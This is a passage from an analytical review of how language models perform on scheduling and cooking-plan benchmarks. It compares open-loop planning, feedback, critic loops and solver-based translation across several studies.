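No column has a "yes" in both rows, so the paper doesn't show how much worse a reasoning model performs without feedback. The rise from 3.1% to about 60% came with both a better model and better information.

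### A better model or better rules?

The correct rules could account for much of the rise. If GPT-4o's wrong labels were scattered at random, only about 15 to 18 of the 65 tasks would have no hands-on action labelled as autonomous. A planner that trusted those labels and filled every gap in the schedule would fail nearly all the other tasks, however well it reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 38 tasks without time constraints, so to do as well without the supplied rules, it would have needed more accurate labels than GPT-4o's.

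In *LRPLAN*, Karthikeyan, Dehlan and colleagues turned TimeArena into an open-loop test by listing all valid actions and their durations at the start and asking for one final plan. They tested two pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same developer, and gave both models in a pair the same kind of direct prompt. The test had 63 problems, each with up to three household, cooking or laboratory tasks.

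| Model | Type | Problems fully completed | Forbidden overlaps | Broken dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 15 | 50 | 76 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 35 | 3 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 9 | 109 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 16 | 31 | 44 |

Given the same information, both reasoning models completed about twice as many problems as their ordinary counterparts. Telling an ordinary model to reason step by step didn't have this effect. With that instruction, GPT-4o completed only 6 problems and its forbidden overlaps rose to 95, while DeepSeek-V3 improved slightly, from 9 problems to 11.

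The same team found that reasoning models can be worse at meeting unstated requirements, a weakness that Recipe2Plan may have hidden by giving models the correct rules. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips within a budget, the reasoning model o3-mini met 54% of the stated requirements and GPT-4o met 42%. But GPT-4o met 85% of the unstated ones, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice, while o3-mini met 79%. The DeepSeek pair showed the same pattern. These gaps are fairly small, and trip planning is a different kind of task from cooking. Still, a reasoning model that had to guess which cooking steps are hands-on would probably score lower than the table shows, though nobody has measured by how much.

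### Would feedback still help?

*ParaCook*, the kitchen test with up to three cooks, has results for reasoning models with and without feedback. Zhang and colleagues also found it too expensive to call a model for every action, so they let it plan a batch of actions, see the results and then plan the next batch. This might have worked for Recipe2Plan too. The table compares success rates for planning in batches with those of the same models writing the whole plan at once.

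| Model | Easy, no feedback | Easy, feedback | Medium, no feedback | Medium, feedback | Hard, no feedback | Hard, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 83% | 69% | 59% | 45% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 79% | 55% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 27% | 96% | 13% | 50% | 0% | 25% |

On average over the three levels, feedback raised GPT-5's score by 4 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 44, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 2. The results with feedback come from a subset of the tasks, apparently about 24 per level, so one task changes a level's score by around four points. The changes for GPT-5 and Gemini may therefore be noise, but Claude's gain is far too large to be. Zhang and colleagues think feedback makes up for weaker planning but can distract models that already reason well.

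Results on Recipe2Plan might differ, because its environment moves the clock forward after each hands-on action, which prevents most overlaps. GPT-4o completed 62 of the 65 tasks that have no time constraints when it had both feedback and the correct rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 38 with the rules alone. It is the stronger model, so it would probably come close to 62 if it also had feedback.

### Why didn't time constraints lower the scores?

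Six of the seven models completed more tasks with time constraints than without them. This is odd, because any schedule that is valid with the constraints is also valid without them. The models must therefore have written different schedules under the two conditions.

Most of the gaps are small. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gained one task, Claude Opus 4.1 lost one, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained three, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each gained five. GPT-5 mini gained the most, with six. That gain would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if GPT-5 mini had repeated all 11 of its successes in the timed version, and the other gaps are too small to be significant. If each model were equally likely to go up or down, six or more of the seven would go up about 6% of the time. The true probability is likely higher, because all seven attempted the same tasks and a quirk of a few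 recipes could move several models together.

So the increase may be due to chance. The lack of a decrease is more surprising, because GPT-4o with feedback completed 59 tasks without time constraints and 14 with them.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models plan well under time constraints but struggle to run actions in parallel. They compare the reasoning models' scores with those of older models, which had feedback. GPT-4o with the correct rules completed 62 tasks in the free version and 18 in the timed one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 38 and 41. By this comparison, Gemini looks weak at parallel actions and strong at deadlines.

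But feedback alone could produce this pattern. It helps GPT-4o repair overlaps in the free version, but it can't undo a missed deadline in the timed version. An open-loop model gets no repairs in either version, so it doesn't lose that help when deadlines are added. The claim about deadlines also doesn't hold for all seven models, since four of them completed fewer timed tasks than GPT-4o, which completed 18.

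The team may still be right that overlaps caused many of the failures, but they don't break down the reasoning models' errors by type. The results on TimeArena are mixed, with o3-mini producing only 3 forbidden overlaps in 63 problems and DeepSeek-R1 producing 31.

Other explanations are possible, but they are conjecture. The printed deadlines may lead a model to check each start time more carefully and notice overlaps. The constraints may also leave fewer decisions to get wrong. In the radish recipe, sautéing the onion, adding the cabbage, stir-frying, adding the radish and seasoning must follow each other with gaps of at most one to three minutes. A model that respects those limits will tend to do the five steps in a row. Without the limits, it can fit steps from the other dish in between, and each added step is another chance to overlap two hands-on jobs.

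Alternatively, the models may have run fewer actions in parallel. This would fit with GPT-4o completing more tasks when Wu and colleagues told it to finish the recipes one by one. A rough check is to multiply a model's average relative efficiency on completed tasks by the average efficiency of the reference plans, which gives the approximate share of the autonomous time that its schedules saved. For GPT-5, this share is 87% in the free version and 83% in the timed one. The share fell for all seven models, by at most 8 points, so the completed schedules were only slightly more sequential with the constraints. The estimate doesn't cover the failed schedules.

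Wu and colleagues could narrow this down without rerunning any model, by checking the schedules from the timed version against the rules of the free version. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's total rose from 41 to 50, for example, nine of its failures would have been due only to missed deadlines. The remaining 15 would involve overlaps, broken dependencies or other errors unrelated to time constraints.

### Newer models

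Nobody appears to have published Recipe2Plan results for any model released after GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so the performance of the strongest models of December 2026 is unknown. They would probably beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the winners of the latest international planning competition on classical planning problems. The most similar cooking test of 2026 models is SIMMER, which doesn't test scheduling. Lu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote faultless plans for 11 of its 100 tasks.

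Running the open-loop test on a new model takes only 130 answers, one for each task in each version. Another 130 answers, in which the model plans from its own guesses instead of the supplied rules, would show how much those rules contribute.

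## Does the failure come from longer schedules or from shared resources?

Recipe2Plan can't separate the effect of longer schedules from that of shared resources, because its tasks average about 26 actions and always have a single cook. Other tests can, because some make tasks longer while allowing any number of actions at once, and others add shared machines, kitchen stations or staff. The cause of failure depends on the model. GPT-4o failed on dependencies alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 handled up to about 200 dependencies but failed once tasks also had to share resources. GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5 handled both in some tests, so their failures need other explanations.

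### Longer tasks with unlimited resources

AsyncHow is a set of 320 everyday tasks adapted from wikiHow articles. One is a trip to a water park, which involves putting on a swimsuit (15 minutes), searching online for a park (an hour), checking its prices and opening dates (15 minutes), buying tickets (5 minutes) and getting into the car (5 minutes). The traveller needs the swimsuit and the tickets before getting into the car. The model is told to assume infinite resources, so steps can overlap unless one depends on another. The shortest possible time is 85 minutes, because the traveller can put on the swimsuit during the online search. Doing one step at a time would take 100 minutes.

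In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang and colleagues tested four models from 2025 and 2026 on these questions without a solver. On average, the models gave the right total time for 94.4% of the tasks, and the weakest model reached 88.8%. The errors could be large. In a two-and-a-half-year plan to become a famous writer, GPT-5-mini read 90 days of practice as 90 hours, so its total was 86 days too short.

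AsyncHow tasks are small, with a median of six steps and three dependencies. Zhang and colleagues therefore built AsyncPlan-XXL, a set of 600 tasks with 5 to 100 steps each. A program generated the dependencies, and Gemini 3 Flash turned them into everyday tasks with realistic durations. As in AsyncHow, resources are unlimited. The table covers six of the twelve task sizes and shows how often each model got both the plan and its total time right.

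| Model | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 98% | 84% | 100% | 90% | 68% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 100% | 94% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96% | 96% | 68% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 52% | 18% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 96% | 83% | 70% | 40% | 19% | 5% |

All four models eventually broke down, but at very different schedule lengths. At 20 steps, about the length of a Recipe2Plan task, Qwen3.6 made no mistakes and GPT-5-mini made few, while Gemini 3 Flash failed four times out of five. At least some models can therefore handle a task of that length.

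Larger tasks also have more dependencies per step. A 5-step task has 3.7 dependencies on average and a 100-step task has 271, so dependencies per step almost quadruple. The number of steps that must wait for two or more others rises from 0.3 to 66 per task. For each of these steps, the model has to find the latest of several finishing times, which Gemini 3 Flash failed to do with the scrambled eggs. The fall from 96% to 5% therefore combines the effects of length and complexity.

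The models also didn't have to write a timetable in this test. The prompt requires the duration of each step, every ordering constraint and the shortest total time in seconds, but it doesn't mention start times. The test is closer to copying a task accurately and finding its longest chain than to scheduling it.

### Wrong answers or no answers?

Zhang and colleagues report that when a direct planner produced a complete answer that a program could read, it usually got every part of the plan's structure right, and otherwise it failed on every part. Across all sizes, about 61% of answers had the right steps, durations and dependencies, and 39% were missing or malformed.

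However, only 39% of the answers also had the right total time, so there is a third group, whose size can be calculated from the detailed results.

| Steps | Missing or malformed | Readable but wrong | Right | Right among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 4% | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 12.5% | 83% | 87% |
| 20 | 8% | 22% | 70% | 76% |
| 30 | 29.5% | 30.5% | 40% | 57% |
| 50 | 47% | 34% | 19% | 36% |
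| 100 | 77% | 18% | 5% | 22% |

Output failures account for nearly two-thirds of failures overall and most of those on the longest tasks. But up to 30 steps, most failures were readable answers that were wrong. In most of these, the model had the right steps, durations and dependencies but calculated the wrong total. The last column shows that this kind of reasoning also got much worse as tasks grew. The column may understate the decline, because the models that still gave readable answers at 100 steps were probably the stronger ones.

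The missing and malformed answers may not be just a formatting problem, as many of them may have come from having to calculate the total time. When the same models only had to list the steps, durations and dependencies for a solver, their answers were almost as long, but just 0.5% of those for 100-step tasks were unusable. They were allowed up to three rewrites in that version, which must have helped, but the other main difference is that they didn't have to work out the total time. A model that did have to could, for example, have used up its output on working and never reached the answer. This remains a guess, because Zhang and colleagues report neither an output limit nor a breakdown of the unreadable answers.

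### Adding shared kitchen stations

AsyncPlan-XXL has no shared resources, so Zhang and colleagues also built Robo Challenge, a set of 140 cooking tasks that do. In a typical kitchen, the grill, cutting board, fryer, boiler, toaster and marinator each hold one item at a time. Some tasks also list robots, each of which can do only one thing at a time. In Robo Challenge, direct planners must give a start time for every action, and a simulator checks the schedule. A schedule counts as correct only if it is valid and as short as possible.

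The tasks come in seven groups of 20, and each group stresses something different. The scores below are averages over the same four models.

| Group | What makes it difficult | Items per task | Correct schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | little | 2.7 | 97.5% |
| Medium | little | 5 | 71.2% |
| Temporal | timing rules beyond simple dependencies | 8 | 53.8% |
| Station | heavily shared stations | 10 | 28.8% |
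| Multi-agent | assigning work to robots | 10 | 17.5% |
| High-speedup | many things to run at once | 17 | 6.2% |
| Optimisation | choosing what to make before a deadline | 7 | 3.8% |

The paper's text gives a range of 3.8% to 28.8% for the hard groups, but that leaves out the temporal group, at 53.8%. Over all 140 tasks, Qwen3.6 was again the best direct planner, at 59.3%, and the average was 39.8%.

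Gemini 3 Flash made a typical mistake in one of the station tasks. It put a fish in the fryer for eight seconds at second 0 and cut a potato in the meantime. It then put the potato in the fryer too early, at second 3, while the fish was still frying. In the correct schedule, the potato goes in at second 8.

The task groups differ in size as well as difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sharing resources. But size alone doesn't explain the results. Models did far worse on the optimisation tasks than on the temporal tasks, even though the temporal tasks have slightly more items. In the two groups with ten items per task, models did worse when they had to assign work to robots than when they only had to share stations.

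The gap between 94.4% on AsyncHow and 39.8% on Robo Challenge also overstates the effect of shared resources, because AsyncHow checks only the total time, whereas Robo Challenge requires a complete timetable in an exact format. The simulator could not parse about 35% of the direct planners' answers on Robo Challenge, even though the tasks have only 8.5 items on average. Another 25.5% could be parsed but were wrong, so 61% of the plans that could be parsed were correct.

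### The same dependencies with and without shared resources

R-ConstraintBench offers a more controlled comparison. Jain and Wetter generated scheduling problems with five layers of tasks, where later layers can depend on earlier ones. The number of dependencies rises from 1 to 200, with ten problems at each level. One version has only these dependencies. Another has the same kind of layered structure plus limited resources, periods when a resource is unavailable, earliest start times, deadlines and pairs of tasks that must not overlap.

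A third version sets the problems in a data centre migration. Each rack of servers must be shut down, unracked, transported, installed and tested, and the team has only one forklift and one transport convoy. The table shows the share of problems solved in each version, weighted so that levels with more dependencies count for more.

| Model | Dependencies only | With shared resources and time limits | Data centre |
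|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 92.4% | 66.1% |
| o3-pro | 88.6% | 93.1% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4 | 98.2% | 18.3% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.9% | 28.9% | 28.2% |
| o4-mini | 60.8% | 25.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

When tasks had dependencies but no shared resources, GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 70% at somewhere between 9 and 18 dependencies, depending on the number of layers. A Recipe2Plan task probably has more dependencies than that, because most steps in a recipe depend on an earlier one. Shared resources may have made GPT-4o's cooking schedules worse, but it would probably have failed many of the tasks even without them.

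Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro most clearly failed because of shared resources and time limits. Both solved around nine in ten problems with dependencies only, but fewer than three in ten after Jain and Wetter added the other rules. Forbidden overlaps made up almost half of these two models' errors. Exceeding a resource's capacity or using it while it was unavailable made up less than 12% of every model's errors. The 12% figure probably understates how hard capacities are to track, because they rarely matter when most pairs of tasks can't overlap anyway.

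Jain and Wetter conclude that the main bottleneck is the interaction of different kinds of constraints, not the depth of the dependencies. This fits the models in the middle of the table, but not GPT-5 and o3-pro, which improved or barely changed, or the weakest models, which were already failing. Jain and Wetter also added all the rules at once, so these results don't show how much the no-overlap rule alone would hurt performance.

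GPT-5 scored 92.4% on R-ConstraintBench but completed at most 40% of the Recipe2Plan tasks, even with the correct rules in the prompt. It could evidently track many dependencies and forbidden overlaps in one answer. One obvious difference between the tests is that Recipe2Plan requires a fast schedule, while R-ConstraintBench requires only a valid one. Cooking also has rules that R-ConstraintBench lacks, such as those about oven temperatures and interrupted actions, and the two tests may have allowed GPT-5 different amounts of reasoning.

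o3-pro's score fell from 93% on the abstract version to 21% on the data centre version. The drop could be due to the realistic wording, but the data centre problems are also bigger at the same level. The simplest sample has one dependency between racks, but each of its two racks also goes through five steps in a fixed order, which makes nine dependencies in all. Grok 4 did better on the data centre version than on the abstract one, so the change of setting didn't hurt every model.

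### Machines and resource pools

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, tested newer models on much larger problems. They used templates to turn 1,132 problems from long-used benchmarks for scheduling programs into text. Thirteen models had to write complete schedules without tools. The main score is the share of schedules that are valid, regardless of speed. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 55.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 29.5%. The average was 15.2%.

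The 262 job-shop problems are the closest to a kitchen with one cook. Each job is a series of steps in a fixed order, and each step needs a particular machine for a fixed time. The no-overlap rule applies to every machine, so each can take only one job at a time. In one example, ten film scenes pass through five studios. Four scenes begin in the same screening room, where they take 54, 61, 74 and 95 hours, so the last of them can't start before hour 189. The best known schedule for all ten scenes takes 590 hours.

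In project scheduling, activities draw on shared pools of resources instead. Suppose a pool has ten workers and three activities need six, four and three of them. The first two can run together, but the third then has to wait. The planner must add up the use of every pool at every moment. In SCHEDBench, the single-mode project problems, where each activity can be carried out in only one way, have four pools each. In multi-mode problems, the planner also chooses between versions of an activity that use different amounts of resources.

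| Problem type | Size | GPT-5.5 | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop, easy | 36 to about 10,000 steps across all three levels | 96% | 14.4% |
| Job-shop, medium | | 100% | 14.7% |
| Job-shop, hard | | 100% | 14.5% |
| Single-mode project, easy | 32 activities | 57% | 10.9% |
| Single-mode project, medium | 62 activities | 23% | 2.6% |
| Single-mode project, hard | 92 or 122 activities | 4% | 0.3% |
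| Multi-mode project, easy | 12 activities | 82% | 33.0% |
| Multi-mode project, medium | 22 activities | 57% | 13.6% |
| Multi-mode project, hard | 32 activities | 31% | 5.8% |

Within each type of project problem, the share of valid schedules falls steeply as activities are added, so length clearly matters. But length can't explain the difference between the types. GPT-5.5 wrote valid schedules for 257 of the 262 job-shop problems, and even the smallest of these has more steps than an easy single-mode project has activities. At 32 activities, it also did worse on multi-mode projects than on single-mode ones, which suggests that choosing between versions of an activity adds difficulty.

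The job-shop result shows that GPT-5.5 can apply a no-overlap rule across a long schedule, at least for machines. Job-shop problems are plausibly easier because the planner needs only two numbers to place each step, the time the machine is next free and the time the job's previous step ends. A pool may be partly free at several different times, so the planner may have to track more numbers.

A job-shop problem also always has a valid schedule, because the planner can run one step at a time. For the ten film scenes, this takes 2,507 hours instead of 590. GPT-5.5 may have done something like this in some cases. Across all problem types, its typical valid schedule was 10.5% worse than the best known, but the average was 741% worse, so a few must have been extremely poor. Sharma and Sharma don't break these figures down by problem type. Doing one activity at a time would also be valid in every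 single-mode project, but GPT-5.5 failed 78% of those, so it was evidently trying for something faster, as GPT-4o was in the kitchen.

### How much of this is wording?

The SCHEDBench scores above come from problems with varied phrasing, constraints in shuffled order, and names from a theme, such as a film studio or a construction project. Sharma and Sharma also wrote a plain version of 470 problems, with standard names and the constraints in their original order. The problems are otherwise identical, so any difference in scores comes from the text.

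| Problem type (100 of each) | GPT-5.5, plain | GPT-5.5, varied | Gemini 3 Flash, plain | Gemini 3 Flash, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop | 98% | 98% | 11% | 11% |
| Multi-mode project | 89% | 53% | 91% | 43% |
| Single-mode project | 82% | 20% | 30% | 12% |

GPT-5.5 solved 82% of the single-mode projects in plain wording, so most of its failures on these problems come from the changed text, not from the length or the shared pools. Job-shop problems may have been unaffected because the text always lists each job's steps in order, even when it shuffles the jobs. In project problems, each dependency is a separate sentence, which the varied version can word in many ways. For example, one template says that an activity can't start until another has ended, while a second template names the earlier activity first. A model that misreads or overlooks one of these sentences can schedule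 an activity too early.

Sharma and Sharma also changed one feature at a time and counted the broken rules per scheduled item. They compared each change with the variation from randomly shuffling or rephrasing the same problems again. Only the order of the constraints had a clear effect, and only for five of the 13 models. For Llama 4 Maverick, reordering typically changed the rate by 0.116 broken rules per item, compared with 0.075 for random variation. Reordering made some schedules better and others worse. The effects of new themes and phrasing were mostly within the random variation.

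This method can't explain GPT-5.5's drop from 82% to 20%. It uses the median change across all problem types, and GPT-5.5 broke no rules on most of the plain problems, so its median change was zero. Sharma and Sharma don't report how many valid schedules GPT-5.5 wrote when only the order or only the phrasing changed. They also don't sort the broken rules by type, so readers can't check whether the extra errors were missed dependencies or overused pools.

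### Did the low scorers reason at all?

Seven of the 13 models, including GPT-5.4, wrote no valid job-shop schedules. GPT-5.4 came last overall with 3.7%, behind much weaker models such as Llama 3.3. Of GPT-5.4's 42 valid schedules, 39 were nurse rosters, which assign staff to shifts and need no arithmetic with durations.

The prompt told every model to print only the schedule, without explanations or reasoning. A reasoning model can still work through a problem before it prints anything if this phase is switched on. Sharma and Sharma report using default settings and leave extended reasoning to future work. They don't list each model's reasoning setting, so it is unclear from the paper whether GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering.

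Some models must have reasoned at length, because the evaluation produced 920 million output tokens from 490 million input tokens, although a schedule is usually shorter than the problem it answers. GPT-5.4's results look like those of a model that didn't. When it was free to write a solver program instead, it solved all 100 job-shop problems it tried, so it had understood them. If several models did answer without working, the 15.2% average reflects quick answers more than planning ability and shouldn't be compared with the reasoning models' results on Recipe2Plan.

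### Details that have nothing to do with timing

In *ParaCook*, the kitchen test with up to three cooks, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of dishes and cooks. Success fell as either rose. Every kitchen had two stations of each kind, and the team thinks this is why a third cook saved little time. With only two cutting boards, one cook often had nothing to do.

However, Zhang and colleagues describe models sending cooks to squares occupied by workstations, having them use stations they weren't next to, and having them pick things up with their hands full. None of these errors involves overlaps or shared stations. Each can ruin the rest of the plan, which assumes that the cook has the ingredient. The team gives no counts, but says that such errors build up as plans get longer.

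The abstract version of the tasks has no map, walking or carrying. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote valid schedules for all of these tasks, but succeeded only 13% of the time in the full kitchen. The description of the abstract version doesn't include stations, so competition for cutting boards and stoves may explain part of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when they ran their four models on the ten asynchronous tasks of Robotouille, the kitchen test that counts small steps. The direct planners failed all ten. Many plans failed at the first or second step, for example because the robot used a table without walking to it. Others cooked the chicken once when the simulator required three cooking actions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the plans would fail in the same way on a purely sequential version of these tasks, so the result is not evidence about whether the models can overlap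 actions.

Recipe2Plan has no walking or carrying, but models must still track oven temperatures and the amount of water in a pot to follow its rules, so similar tracking errors may explain some of the open-loop failures there too.

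## Can a faulty schedule be corrected before it is run?

If a kitchen is predictable, a program given its rules can check every overlap and deadline in a schedule before the cook begins. Feedback from the environment arrives only after an action has started, when the oil may already be too hot. Rejecting a draft before cooking takes only computing time.

Someone has to write down the correct rules for the checking program. In Recipe2Plan, these rules include the annotators' labels, which GPT-4o and the other older models had to guess. Criticism from such a program can therefore give a model facts it lacked, as well as catch its mistakes.

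### Sending the errors back to the model

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose a loop in which a language model writes a plan, which separate programs called critics then check. Each critic covers one kind of rule, such as dependencies or the use of equipment. If the plan passes every check, the system outputs it. Otherwise a controller program combines the problems the critics found into a new prompt, and the model writes another plan.

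A critic can say only that the schedule is wrong, point out one error, list every error, or suggest a change. The Blocksworld test with Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to the first kind, since the model only got another attempt. Attempts after the second rarely helped.

If the critics are correct and cover every rule, the system can never output an invalid plan. It can still output nothing, because it depends on the model to propose a valid one. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of a disguised version of the same puzzle. The critic was equally reliable in both, but the model had more trouble proposing plausible plans for the disguised version.

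Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on four kinds of scheduling task in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*. For up to ten rounds, each new prompt contained the original task, the model's last answer and the critics' comments.

| Task | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, ten rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
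| Travel within a budget (TravelPlanner) | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a free slot in calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Every score rose, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o may have gained so much on trips because many of its single answers shared a fault that one comment could fix, such as a wrong format. That would also explain why its single answers scored lower than those of the much smaller GPT-4o mini (6.2%). On the 200 longest trips, with ten cities each, ten rounds raised GPT-4o only from 0 correct plans to 6, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 8 to 15.

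The guarantee also covers only what the critics check. In the meeting task, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible, but the only critic besides the format check checks for conflicts in time and place, so it would approve a plan to meet just one friend.

### The Recipe2Plan trial

Wu and colleagues tried the same kind of loop on cooking schedules. They sampled 20 tasks that GPT-4o had failed when it planned step by step with feedback. GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, started from the same failed plans and had up to ten rounds to revise them. Each model repaired 3 of the 20. The 95% Wilson interval is 5% to 36%, so the true repair rate is uncertain but clearly not high.

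The critics covered missing steps, wrong durations, overlaps, interruptions, dependencies, time constraints and equipment. The overlap critic's message begins with the rule that the cook can't start another action during a continuous one. It then lists the clashing pairs, such as steps 0 and 1 of a pancake recipe, and ends "Please adjust the timeline to avoid the conflict." The message doesn't include either step's end time or the earliest time the other could start. The model has to work these out itself, which may be one of the things it got wrong originally.

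Fixing one clash can create another. In the invented task from earlier, the cook chops and slices at minute 0, bakes at 6, stirs at 8 and butters at 11. The critic reports that the chopping and slicing clash. If the model moves the slicing to minute 4, it ends at 7, so the baking now starts too early. If the model then moves the baking to minute 7, the buttering starts too early. A model that fixes only the reported errors needs three rounds. Moving the chopping to minute 3 would have solved everything at once, but the critic's message includes only the clashing pair, not which of the two to move.

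The 20 tasks were also unusually hard. GPT-4o with feedback had failed only six tasks without time constraints, so at least 14 of the 20 must have had them. Nearly all its failures on tasks with time constraints were missed deadlines. A missed deadline ends the run, so the failed plans were probably incomplete, and the models had to repair the beginning and write the rest. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how well criticism would repair a complete open-loop schedule whose main fault is overlaps.

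Wu and colleagues also gave the models 18 valid plans and asked them to look for a faster version. Only 10 plans were still valid after GPT-4o's changes, and 8 after o1-mini's. The plans that stayed valid became slower on average, with relative efficiency falling by 2.6 points for GPT-4o and 3.9 for o1-mini. GPT-4o's ten had started at about 96% of the reference efficiency, so they had little room to improve. A program could easily prevent these losses by keeping the old plan unless the new one is both valid and faster.

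Both models are two years old. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had the correct rules, its open-loop schedules were already valid for about 60% of the tasks, so a newer model might need less criticism and make better use of it.

### Repairing the draft with a program

A program that can find a schedule's errors can sometimes fix them too. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that does this for seven types of optimisation problem, including job-shop scheduling. While the model writes, FALCON blocks any token that would break the answer's format. A repair program then turns the answer into a valid solution. For job-shop problems, the repair program corrects the list of steps and sorts them into an order that respects each job's sequence. FALCON takes several samples and keeps the best.

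FALCON's answers are always valid, because the repair program would produce a valid solution even from a nonsensical draft. The model's planning can therefore be judged only by the quality of the solutions, not by the 100% validity rate. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the quality lost in a repair is at most proportional to how badly the draft broke the rules.

The same idea would work for Recipe2Plan without time constraints. A program could keep the model's order of actions and delay each hands-on action until the cook is free, along with everything that depends on it. This repair always succeeds if the order is possible and the program has the correct labels.

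Deadlines make correcting a schedule much harder, because a delay can break a rule. In the baked potato schedule, the butter melts by minute 25 and the cook must pour it by 27. If the repair program delays the end of the cutting to minute 30 to make room for another job, it also has to delay the melting. With several such limits in two recipes, the program has to search for times that satisfy all of them, which is what a solver does.

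### Letting a solver choose the start times

With a solver, the model doesn't write a schedule at all. It translates the task into a formal list of actions and rules, and the solver calculates the start times. For the invented task, the translation would amount to:

- *t*(stir) ≥ *t*(boil) + 8 and *t*(stir) ≥ *t*(chop) + 4
- *t*(bake) ≥ *t*(preheat) + 6 and *t*(bake) ≥ *t*(slice) + 3
- *t*(butter) ≥ *t*(bake) + 5
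- chopping, slicing, stirring and buttering may not overlap
- the makespan should be as small as possible

The start times are the unknowns. The solver tries different orders for the hands-on actions, and whenever it sets one start time, it rules out the times that conflict with it for the other actions. It outputs only schedules that meet every constraint, so it can't have the cook chop and slice at once. Here it would find a 13-minute schedule.

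Similarly, capacity constraints limit how much shared equipment can be in use at once, so a fryer that holds one item can't take the potato until the fish is out. CP-SAT, a free solver from Google, handles all of these constraints. It can also prove that a schedule is the shortest possible, or that no valid schedule exists because the rules contradict each other.

Zhang and colleagues, who created AsyncPlan-XXL and Robo Challenge, had the same four models translate the tasks for the CP-SAT solver. On AsyncPlan-XXL, which has tasks of up to 100 steps, the resulting plans were valid and as short as possible in 94% of tasks, compared with 39% when the models planned directly. On Robo Challenge, which involves shared kitchen stations, the average was 98.8%, compared with 39.8% for direct planning.

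As the tasks grew, scores fell only slightly for three of the four models, which still reached at least 94% at 100 steps, but GPT-5-mini fell to 41%. The translating models were allowed three rewrites, which must have helped.

### Why a second formal language mostly failed

The same models also translated the tasks into PDDL2.1, a version of the standard planning language that includes durations. These are the translations mentioned earlier. On AsyncPlan-XXL, only 5% of them led to correct plans, and none did at 80 steps or more. On Robo Challenge, 51% did.

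PDDL2.1 has no direct way to state that step 2 must come before step 4. The model has to define a fact such as "step 2 is done", make it an effect of step 2, and require it as a condition for starting step 4. It also has to list the completion of every step in the goal. If the model omits any of these, the solver may still return a plan that ignores a dependency or leaves out a step. The models' PDDL2.1 files contained only 10% of the correct dependencies, compared with 99% for CP-SAT.

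The models also added conditions that weren't in the task. In a chocolate cake recipe, GPT-5-mini made baking wait until the oven was hot and the pans were greased, so its plan took 62 minutes instead of 53. Most cooks would probably have made the same assumption.

To find out whether the models had misunderstood the tasks or only struggled with the formal languages, Zhang and colleagues added an intermediate step. The model wrote a plain list of actions, durations and dependencies, and a fixed program converted it into either formal language. In a third version, the program converted the correct list instead of one written by a model. The table shows the share of correct plans on tasks with 10 to 100 steps.

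| What the solver received | PDDL2.1 | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own translation | 0.1% | 83.4% |
| The model's plain list, converted by a program | 79.3% | 92.8% |
| The correct list, converted by a program | 83.9% | 100% |

With the plain list, the share of correct plans from PDDL2.1 rose from almost none to nearly four in five. The models had therefore understood most of the tasks but couldn't write consistent PDDL2.1. The remaining gap comes mostly from the conversion and the PDDL2.1 solver, which failed on 16% of the tasks even with perfect input.

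However, the comparison of the two languages is uneven. In the CP-SAT version, the models filled in a short form with the actions and dependencies instead of writing solver code, and a program turned the form into the solver's variables. The form is nearly the same as the plain list, so the models had an easier job with CP-SAT. The results are evidence for a simple format at least as much as for a particular solver.

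DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own CP-SAT translations were correct 48% of the time in this experiment but about 98% of the time for the same task sizes in the main test, and this difference is unexplained. The 48% result pulled the CP-SAT average down to 83.4%, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

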